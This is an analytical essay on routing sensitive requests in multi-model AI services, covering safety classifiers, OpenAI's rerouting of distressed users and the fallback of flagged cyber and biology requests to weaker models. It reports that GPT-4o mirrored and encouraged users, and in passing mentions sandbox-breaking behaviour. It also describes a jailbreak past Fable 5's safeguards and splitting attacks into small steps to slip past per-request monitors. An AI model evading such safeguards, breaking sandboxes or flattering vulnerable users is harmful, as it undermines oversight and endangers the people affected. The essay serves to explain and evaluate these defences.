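# Sensitive requests in systems that route between AI models: special handling at the router or judgement by the specialists

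## How a request is routed, and what makes it sensitive

Many AI services that look like a single assistant run on several language models. A small model may handle routine questions because it is cheaper to run, while a large one handles hard questions. A service for hospitals or programmers may add models that specialize in medicine or code. A router decides which model or role answers each request. Users rarely see the router, but its choice can determine whether they get a full answer, a guarded one or a refusal.

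Research on routers has mostly focused on balancing cost and quality. A harder problem is how to handle harmful requests, requests whose answers could be used to cause harm, and requests from people in distress. The router can send these requests to a dedicated destination, or it can route them by subject as usual, for example to a medical model, and let that model judge how to respond.

### From request to answer

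Suppose a service has four specialists: medical, security, legal and general. A specialist is a model or role that the operator has set up for one subject through training, instructions or special access. A user asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous.

*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes an open-source router in enough detail to trace the painkiller question through it. The router first runs a set of tests on the message in parallel. Some are simple checks of keywords, language, length or the user's role, and take less than a millisecond. Others use small neural classifiers to estimate the subject or difficulty, and take roughly 10 to 120 milliseconds. Every test returns a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1. The router then checks these results against the operator's rules, which combine tests with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a rule might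 apply when the subject is medicine and the user is not a member of staff. If several rules match, the router by default uses the one with the highest priority. It picks a model from that rule's list of candidates and forwards the request to the server that hosts it. The painkiller question matches the rule for medicine and goes to the medical specialist.

How does the router pick among candidates? Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, write the usual aim as one score. For each model the router estimates the quality of the answer and the cost of producing it, and chooses the model with the highest value of

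(1 − λ) × quality − λ × cost,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the operator or user cares about cost. Suppose a large model has quality 0.9 and cost 0.8, and a small one quality 0.7 and cost 0.1. With λ at 0.2 the large model wins narrowly, 0.56 to 0.54. With λ at 0.5 the small one wins easily, 0.30 to 0.05. *RouteJudge* (2026) adds speed and the particular needs of a task to what routers weigh, and describes several ways to get the estimates. A router can compare the request with earlier ones on which the models' performance is already known. It can use a trained predictor. Or it can try a cheap model first and call a stronger one only if the first answer looks weak, an arrangement that engineers call a cascade. The router can also be a language model in its own right, as in *Router-R1* (2025), where it reasons between calls and may consult several models before it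 answers.

That score doesn't include harm unless the operator counts it as part of "quality". A router built for safety has to measure harm directly. In *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026), the router predicts how likely each model is to produce a harmful output for the request, and chooses the model with the lowest predicted probability. The corresponding measure for a single model is its harm rate, the share of harmful requests to which it gives a harmful answer.

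### What a specialist can be

Operators build specialists in three quite different ways, and the difference affects what anyone can expect of a specialist's judgement.

The most literal kind is a separately trained model. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) tests a version in which each expert is a small set of extra weights, trained on one subject and added to a shared base model. A classifier predicts the prompt's subject and sends the whole prompt to the matching expert. It chose the right subject 99.7% of the time. But when a prompt combined a mathematics problem with a yes-or-no reading question, the classifier had to send both to one expert, and results on the reading part were considerably worse than with a method that could change experts within a prompt. The four-specialist service faces the same difficulty when a nurse asks about an overdose and her legal liability for it.

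Two specialists, such as a medical and a legal one, can also be the same model with different instructions. The router of Liu and colleagues can replace the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) or put extra text in front of it, and each rule can have its own text. This approach takes few resources, but the instructions add no training, and a trick that works on the underlying model may well work on every specialist built on it.

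Some models are available only to approved users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how the answers differ. When asked for a working exploit of a published software flaw, default GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions. The same model, set for verified defenders, wrote and documented the exploit, but declined when then asked to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, built the attack and ran it on a test service. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect this first version to be much more capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar split between two versions of the same underlying model.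 Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

A restricted specialist may have no more knowledge than the public model. It differs in how much it will do and for whom, so the router needs reliable information about the user before it can send a request there. That information comes from outside the conversation. OpenAI reviews each application for trusted access and considers the applicant's identity and intended use.

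Routing between models differs from routing inside a single mixture-of-experts model, where a gate trained jointly with the experts activates parts of one network. *ScoutRoute* (2026) points out that such a gate cannot be carried over to a collection of independent models.

### What makes a request sensitive

Writers on AI use "sensitive" in different senses. Liu and colleagues sketch a healthcare configuration in which sensitive queries must stay on the organisation's own machines to protect privacy. *Learning to Steer* (2025) applies the word to legal, financial and health questions that are mostly harmless but on which a model should not give definitive advice. For a router that has to deal with danger, a request is sensitive if it is harmful, could be used for harm as well as good, or comes from someone who may be at risk, whatever its subject or need for privacy.

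A plainly harmful request can be judged by its wording alone, because no likely fact about the user would make it acceptable. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example of what the company's models are trained to refuse.

A dual-use request is one whose answer helps both legitimate and harmful work. The same OpenAI announcement gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a repair or a break-in. *ConceptGuard* (2026) defines a dual-use concept as one that is harmless in itself and becomes good or bad depending on the context, and it excludes subjects on which even seeking information is risky. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people perceive refusals, similarly sorts requests into benign, ambiguous and malicious, where an ambiguous request is one that a reader could reasonably take either way.

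A user might ask the four-specialist service to show that a flaw in a website's login page can be exploited. The request may come from the site owner's security team, which needs proof before it can get the repair scheduled, or from a stranger. The two messages can be identical, in which case nothing in the text can distinguish them. OpenAI says that cybersecurity risk generally depends on the user and on signals of trust as well as on the model.

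The painkiller question is ordinary clinical work when a nurse asks it, but it calls for a very different reply if the user wrote twenty minutes earlier of wanting to die. That user is in danger, not malicious. The evidence is in the conversation, but the router may not use it. Most routers decide from the current message alone, according to Xue and colleagues, although 41% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of a million real user interactions, have more than one turn. In their milder example, "what should I eat?" follows a discussion of COVID symptoms, and a router that receives only those words will miss that the question is about diet during illness. Giving the router the whole history can also cause errors, because a long earlier passage can outweigh the latest message.

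Classifying requests by subject helps little with any of this, even though routers can be very good at it. "Medicine" is the right label for both the nurse's request and the request from the person in distress, and "security" is the right label for both the site owner's request and the stranger's.

### Flags and their errors

To find sensitive requests, a service usually adds a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags requests or answers as potentially harmful. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers as separate systems alongside its main model. A classifier's makers choose what it is built to detect. The ready-made safety tests in the router of Liu and colleagues check for personal data and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The painkiller question contains neither, and the login request might not either. To catch these requests,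 an operator would have to write rules for them or add another classifier.

A classifier can make two kinds of error: it can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or let a sensitive one through (a miss). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* records a false positive from June 2026, when the question "What is protein?" moved a user of Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

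Two ratios describe the balance between misses and false alarms. Recall is the share of truly sensitive requests that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are truly sensitive. Suppose the four-specialist service receives 10,000 requests in a day, 100 of them truly sensitive, and its classifier flags 150, 80 of them correctly. Recall is 80%, because the classifier missed 20 sensitive requests, and precision is 53%, because it flagged 70 harmless ones. The operator can shift the balance by changing how confident the classifier must be to flag a request. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. For jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.65 for a public chatbot and 0.9 for an internal tool, where false alarms are the greater nuisance.

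### What a router can do with a sensitive request

Once a request carries a flag, the operator has to decide what follows. One family of answers is special routing, which means sending a request somewhere other than its usual specialist because it looks sensitive. The router can also stop the request altogether, or let it continue on its normal path:

- Block it. In the system of Liu and colleagues, a matching safety rule returns a fixed message, and no model ever receives the request. The nurse and the person who wants to die get the same text.
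- Send it to a more careful model. This might be one that reasons for longer before it replies, or one with better training for delicate conversations. OpenAI took this course in 2025, when it began to have ChatGPT's router, introduced with GPT-5, move conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model.
- Send it to a less capable model, which has less to offer an attacker. When the weaker model answers in place of the one first chosen, the arrangement is a fallback. Claude Fable 5.2 works this way, with Opus 4.8 answering blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 blocked biology requests, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes.
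- Attach a warning and pass it on to the usual specialist. Liu and colleagues propose blocking suspected jailbreaks at a confidence of 0.9 or more and adding a warning header between 0.4 and 0.9. A header is a label on the network message, which other software can read and log but which does not by itself become part of the model's prompt. For the specialist to take the warning into account, the router has to put it into the instructions, and the same system allows for that with what its authors call "safety preambles".
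- Treat it like any other request. The security specialist receives the login request as a normal piece of work and decides for itself whether to help.

Even if the router sends a request to its usual specialist, with or without a warning, it must decide how much of the conversation and which facts about the user to include. If it forwards only the last message, the medical specialist receives a question about doses without what the user wrote twenty minutes earlier.

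## The case for sending people in distress to a more careful model

Operators usually move a person in distress to another model to give them a better answer. Some models handle delicate conversations better than others, and people tend to pick a model for its price, speed or manner, seldom with a crisis in mind. If a crisis does arise, a router can switch them to a model better suited to it.

The main example is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its router already chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that when OpenAI's systems detected signs of acute distress, the router would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI argued that reasoning models spend more time on the context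 of a message. It also trains them with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

Overriding the user's choice is the contentious part of the plan, and the older model GPT-4o shows why OpenAI might want to do it. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026, attributes both the model's popularity and its potential for harm to its tendency to form emotional bonds with users by mirroring and encouraging them. If that is right, some people will be most attached to the model least suited to a crisis. But the report also describes Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, who believes that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April.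 His account can't establish how another model would have done, but it suggests that replacing a model someone trusts in the middle of a crisis could also do harm.

### From a reasoning model to a faster one

By late September OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router decided message by message and that each switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a user who is talking to GPT-4o about work writes that nothing seems worth it any more, the router can send that message to the more careful model and the next one, about dinner, back to GPT-4o.

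This keeps the interruption short, but the router must still take earlier messages into account, or it would send a later question about painkiller doses back to the original model. OpenAI had described its router as choosing based on the conversation's context, as this case requires.

Turley also described a wider trigger than the September announcement, which had given acute distress as its example. He spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", a category that could include grief, a break-up or an affectionate remark. He also added a second possible destination, so the receiving model could be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users had identified a variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many users were angry that the switches were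 hard to notice and impossible to turn off.

On 3 October OpenAI changed its router to send signs of distress to GPT-5 Instant, which could reply sooner. This applied if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. Instant was the model that most ChatGPT users got by default, and OpenAI had retrained it to recognise distress, calm a conversation and point people to crisis services. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Instant now performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on these messages, but the company gave no figures with that statement. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a policy sheet from the same month, describes the same arrangement.

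After the change, a distressed message from a person on GPT-4o still moved to a newer model with better training for the situation. A person on the automatic setting would have had Instant for most everyday messages anyway, so the safety rule changed little for them. It now mainly kept distressed messages from going to the slower model. OpenAI had moved much of the careful handling from the router into the default model.

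In December 2025 OpenAI made another change that is easy to confuse with this one. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for 11 December announced that users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan would no longer be switched automatically to reasoning models. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose reasoning themselves. OpenAI said the purpose was "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interpreted the change as a way to save money, and added that OpenAI was no longer sending distressed users to its reasoning model. That is true, but for most of these users OpenAI had already redirected such messages ten weeks earlier. The December change ended automatic switching for hard questions, and OpenAI did not mention distress when it announced the change.

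### The practice in late 2026

Over the following year, ChatGPT stopped and later resumed switching models for difficult tasks. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described an Instant setting that could again pass complex tasks to a reasoning model, and users could turn this off. That summer OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for how much thought goes into an answer. Moving it up was supposed to feel like waiting for the same model to think for longer. On such a system, sending someone to a more careful model might only mean giving the same model more time.

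The clearest later evidence about safety switching is OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026. On the Plus and Pro plans, Instant no longer moved to a higher level of thinking for complex requests, but ChatGPT could "still switch automatically for safety". The page did not define safety or say what ChatGPT would switch to. It also mentioned extra checks on risky biology and cybersecurity requests, so safety switching may cover those as well as distress.

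By November OpenAI had revised *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and cut the paragraph, including the part about complex requests. It did not say there that either practice had changed, and it is as likely to have been tidying the help page as changing its policy. ChatGPT probably still moved some conversations for safety in the autumn of 2026. It is unclear whether distress was one of the triggers, or which model answered after the switch.

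### What the October 2025 results measured

OpenAI published its evidence in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. The company had worked with more than 170 clinicians and written detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It then tested the retrained model in two ways.

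In the first test, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new GPT-5 with earlier models, including GPT-4o, by rating more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. In the second, automated graders scored the new GPT-5 and the 15 August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The score is the share of replies that met OpenAI's guides.

| Area | Responses rated by clinicians | Reduction in undesired answers, against GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
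|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the more useful of the two for judging the rerouting because they compared the same two models it involved. In October, the router sent messages that triggered it from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5 Instant. The clinicians found a substantial improvement in every area, although they disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases. They came from a network whose members also wrote ideal responses for OpenAI and advised it on its approach, so the test was not fully independent.

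The automated scores call for more caution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the newest tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. The August model was therefore bound to score low on them, and the rise from 27% to 92% exaggerates the improvement an ordinary user would have noticed. On two established self-harm tests the gains were smaller, from 87% to 93% for messages expressing intent and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions. The retraining seems to have done little harm elsewhere. Accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

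All these figures compare one model with another, and none compares distressed messages that the router moved with similar messages it left alone. They support OpenAI's choice of which model should handle distressed messages, but they don't show how often people in distress reached that model.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the share of distressed messages to which the user's own model gives an undesired answer, *b* the same share for the destination, and *r* the router's recall. With routing in place, the share of undesired answers is

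r × b + (1 − r) × a,

and the improvement over having no router is r × (a − b). Suppose *a* is 20%. A reduction of 52%, the clinicians' figure for suicide and self-harm, makes *b* 9.6%. If the router catches 90% of distressed messages, the overall share falls to 10.6%. If it catches 30%, the share falls only to 16.9%. The clinicians' ratings would be identical in both cases. The real gain may be smaller than the formula suggests, because an oblique message that the router misses is probably also one that the older model handles badly.

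OpenAI came closest to measuring the whole system when it used real traffic to estimate how often replies fell short of its guides. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, that rate fell by 65% after the company introduced "additional safeguards and the improved model". Routing may have contributed to the drop, but OpenAI did not separate its effect from that of the retraining.

OpenAI also did not publish the share of harmless messages that its router moved, so outsiders have little evidence. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, self-published by the user lex-au, describes a test in which a plain request to condense the last reply stayed with the chosen model, while the same request with praise and a pet name for the chatbot went to the safety variant. One pair of messages can't give an error rate, but the example fits Turley's wider trigger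 of emotional topics, and it is hard to see what the user gained from the switch.

Wrongly flagging a message does less harm when the router sends it to a more careful model than when the router blocks it. The user still gets an answer from a capable model, perhaps in a tone they like less. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for flagging messages and accept more false positives, which OpenAI considers unavoidable when looking for something so rare.

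### If the default model is good enough

The formula also expresses the main objection to the detour, which is that even a perfect router gains nothing when the user's own model handles distress as well as the destination does (*a* = *b*). OpenAI came close to conceding this on 3 October 2025, when it judged Instant as good as its reasoning model. An operator in that position could drop the detour for its default users and work on the model itself instead.

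Much of OpenAI's later work focused on how the models themselves handle sensitive conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation, and giving it short notes on earlier risks. It reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, and does not mention routing. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench, a test of the models' own replies that more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists helped build.

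The default models have become much safer, by OpenAI's measures and by others. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from October 2026, reports OpenAI's finding that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage dependence. If the default model already follows policy in 99% of responses, sending people to a more careful model could improve at most about one response in a hundred on a test like OpenAI's.

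However, companies can judge a model "good enough" too early. In the week that OpenAI published its October 2025 results, the Guardian sent the updated default model several messages hinting at suicidal thoughts and received alarming replies. Briefly's *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?* reproduces a message that expressed doubts about wanting to live and asked about high places open to the public. OpenAI was then routing distressed users to this same model, so routing provided no safeguard against these failures.

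A router looking for emergencies would also miss a lot of distress. Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida* describes an internal OpenAI document which estimates that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships. According to the document, some replies intensify people's emotions or make their situation worse. Sending all these conversations to the more careful model would make it a second default, so improving the model that already answers them seems more sensible.

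Defenders of rerouting can reply that a service rarely runs only its best model. GPT-4o stayed available to paying ChatGPT users until 13 February 2026, more than four months after OpenAI retrained Instant. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still talked to it each day, but Mint notes that this could mean hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom used it because of an emotional bond. For them *a* was still well above *b*, and the router could send their most worrying messages to a safer model while they kept access to GPT-4o.

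OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to push users to safer alternatives. By then the router had been moving some of GPT-4o's sensitive conversations to another model for months, so the company evidently did not consider rerouting a sufficient answer to an unsafe model. Rerouting worked better as a temporary measure until the model was retired.

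When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model in the API, the interface through which other companies build on its models. The routing OpenAI announced was a ChatGPT feature, so a developer who kept a companion app on GPT-4o could not assume that the routing came with the model.

Cheaper models are a more lasting reason to keep routing people in distress to a more careful model. In late 2026 ChatGPT's free users got a version of Luna, the fastest and least expensive model in its family, while subscribers could use the stronger Sol. Transluce's encouraging result was for Sol. Free users need no special destination if Luna handles a crisis equally well. Otherwise, the original argument of September 2025 applies fully to them, because they cannot choose the better model themselves.

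## The case for sending dangerous requests to a less capable model

A router can send a dangerous request to a less capable model even if that model judges the request no better, or somewhat worse, than the original model would. The aim is to limit what an attacker could gain from the answer, and a model that lacks the skill to plan a new attack can't supply one, even if someone tricks it. By contrast, when a router moves a conversation with a person in distress, the new model has to handle it better than the old one.

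Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for what an attacker gains: help in causing serious harm that the person could not have found elsewhere, for instance through a search engine. The expected harm from a malicious request is then roughly

c × u,

where *c* is the chance that the model gives real help and *u* is the uplift from that help. Suppose a strong model gives in to 5% of malicious requests, and its help is worth 100 on some scale of harm. The expected harm is 5. A weaker model might give in four times as often, to 20% of requests, but if its help is worth only 10, the expected harm falls to 2. The weaker model has worse judgement and is still the safer place to send the request. This holds only for requests that the router flags, since a miss leaves the attacker with the strong model.

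The argument is strongest for dual-use requests, where better judgement might not help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A question about those toxins could come from a drug developer or a poisoner, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. An operator that can't tell who is asking can still send the question to a less capable model, which would give the drug developer some help while giving a poisoner less than the best model could.

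### Earlier release for everyone else

The companies' strongest argument is that sending dangerous requests to a less capable model lets them offer a more capable one to people who never ask anything dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure companies, because it did not yet have safeguards it trusted for a public release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Classifiers moved requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model. A financial analyst or a web designer could use nearly all of the new model's abilities. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no requests moved to the older model.

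Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with crude classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. It argues that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The dates fit this claim, since the company announced a much narrower biology classifier on 7 August, about two months after the launch. But the length of the delay is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company had a commercial interest in releasing early.

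The early release also depended more on the broad classifiers than on the fallback, since Anthropic could have launched Fable 5 on the same day with classifiers that refused every flagged request. Fallback makes broad classifiers tolerable because, as with distress, people flagged by mistake still get an answer. But attackers may get one too, so fallback is riskier than a block, and an operator can justify the extra risk only if the weaker model's help would be of little use to them.

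Anthropic's launch results don't show how far an attacker would have got with Opus 4.8. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks, but in that test flagged requests were blocked rather than sent to Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In August, Anthropic made the more modest claim that Opus 5, which by then received the biology requests, can't give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5. There is some evidence of a capability gap in biology. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

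### OpenAI's switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

OpenAI introduced a fallback four months before Anthropic released Fable 5. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

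A monitor checked traffic in two stages. A fast classifier first checked whether a message or answer was about cybersecurity. If it was, a slower reasoning model compared it with a written list of categories. The list distinguished low-risk dual-use work, high-risk dual-use work (such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning) and harmful actions (such as stealing data). OpenAI then routed some of the high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* calls "less cyber-capable".

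OpenAI first applied the checks to accounts. It kept a running record of each account's risk, and a developer who had lost GPT-5.3-Codex could get it back by joining the programme for verified defenders. Because that programme would not suit everyone, the company planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. If the check applies to her whole account, a programmer who spends one afternoon testing a login page for flaws could also lose the stronger model for unrelated work, such as redesigning the page. A request-level check sends only the security test to GPT-5.2.

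Account-level checks can also use an account's history to find patterns that no single request shows. One of the remaining risks OpenAI lists is that an attacker might split a campaign into many small, low-risk steps. A router that judges each request separately would send those steps to the strong model.

GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's tests on simulated network attacks, where a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. On the 11 scenarios that both models attempted, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2 passed seven. Across all 15 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%) and GPT-5.2 passed seven (47%), but OpenAI had not run GPT-5.2 on four newly added scenarios, which the 47% counts as failures.

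The security company Irregular found no such gap in its own tests for OpenAI. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 80% at finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 86% and 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both scored 53% on evading detection. Irregular ran the models with different supporting software, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, an attacker sent to GPT-5.2 would have lost nothing on these tasks.

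GPT-5.2 also followed OpenAI's cybersecurity policy slightly more often than GPT-5.3-Codex did. Some of the protection may therefore have come from sending requests to a more cautious model, which is closer to OpenAI's reasoning for how it handles distress.

OpenAI relied more on the model itself for GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model released in September 2026 and the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. Neither document mentions switching to a weaker model. On the API, suspicious cybersecurity traffic leads to an error or a temporary loss of access,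 according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some support to the argument about early release. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. The lack of a fallback cannot explain the whole delay, because OpenAI was also working on the separate risk that the model would take unauthorised actions.

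### How Claude falls back

Anthropic has made fallback a standard part of its stronger models. When the classifiers flag something, Claude runs the same request on an Opus model and labels the answer with that model's name, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers check the user's request and everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so a harmless question about a long document can set off a fallback because of something in the document.

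ChatGPT's router decided message by message in 2025, but a Claude conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Even then, the original request may set off the classifier again because it is still in the conversation. Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves. If they do, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so developers don't pay for attempts that the classifiers would probably stop again.

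The destination depends on both the model and the field:

| Model first chosen | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Frontier model development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | Blocked on the API |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
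| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the pairs for the two Opus models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names no fallback for the newest model in the last two fields. Fallback now also covers Sonnet 5.5, which is cheaper than the Opus models. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Sonnet 5 as the permitted substitute for Sonnet 5.5.

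In the table, Opus 5 receives biology requests from Fable, but some of its own cybersecurity requests go to another model. Anthropic considers it weak enough to take the former but too strong to answer the latter. "Less capable" therefore has to mean less capable in the relevant field, and a model's general rank is a poor guide to where a router should send a request.

Frontier model development covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing specialised AI chips or building the systems that train very large models. Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable's answers in this field without telling users, but after protests it switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, as Willison recorded. The motive is partly commercial, since Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the flagged requests could help to develop competing AI models, which the company's terms restrict. The case for using a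 less capable model still applies, because a weaker assistant also gives a rival less help.

The case for using a less capable model doesn't apply to attempts to extract a model's reasoning, which a competitor could use to train an imitation, because a weaker model's reasoning may be worth copying too. At launch, Anthropic sent suspected copying attempts on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The API now doesn't recommend a substitute model for requests to reproduce the model's reasoning, so they remain refused, and Opus 5 and 5.5 block them. For Fable 5 and 5.1 in Anthropic's apps, the company's help page still lists such attempts among the requests that may fall back to another model.

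A fallback doesn't guarantee an answer, because Opus has its own safety systems. Suppose someone asks Fable 5.2 to prove that a flaw in a login page can be exploited. A classifier flags the request, and it goes to Opus 4.8, whose classifiers may also block it, or the model itself may decline. The user can reword the request or, for legitimate defensive work, apply for verified access. A developer can name up to three substitutes, and if all of them decline, the last refusal is the final response.

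A request goes to a weaker model only when a classifier flags it. Anthropic distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself, and when Fable declines a request on its own judgement, the request does not go to a weaker model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after its launch, Fable 5 was at the centre of a dispute over how much harm a weaker model could do. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

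Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defends the model by comparing it with weaker ones. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with less capable models from several companies, and many found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had not reached any of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

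The company was arguing that *u* in the formula was close to zero. Fable 5 had given help that its safeguards should have prevented, but an attacker could have got the same help from a model already on the market. By the same reasoning, Anthropic lets Opus 4.8 answer flagged requests as a fallback, because its answers should add little to what an attacker can already do.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour that the researchers had reported, although it raises more false alarms in routine programming. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests was one of the models that had found the same flaws. For these requests, the fallback does little to hinder an attacker unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. Sending them to Opus 4.8 was hardly necessary if Anthropic was right about the risk, and was doubtful protection if the government was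 right to worry.

There is still a reasonable case for the new classifier. Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests so that a person who gets slightly past the safeguards is still some way from dangerous help, and closing a known gap restores that distance. It is less clear what persuaded the government to lift the controls, because the comparison with weaker models was Anthropic's own and the company had also strengthened its safeguards by then.

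### When the weaker model catches up

A comparison between a model and the tools already available goes out of date as those tools improve. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that starts with how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would now rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

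This trend is reassuring if the fallback model never changes, because attackers gain less and less from Opus 4.8 as public tools improve. But if the operator replaces it with a newer model, sending dangerous requests to the fallback can do more harm than leaving them with the strong model. In the earlier example, the weaker model complied with 20% of malicious requests and its help was worth 10. If its successor complies just as often but its help is worth 40, the expected harm rises from 2 to 8, compared with 5 for the strong model.

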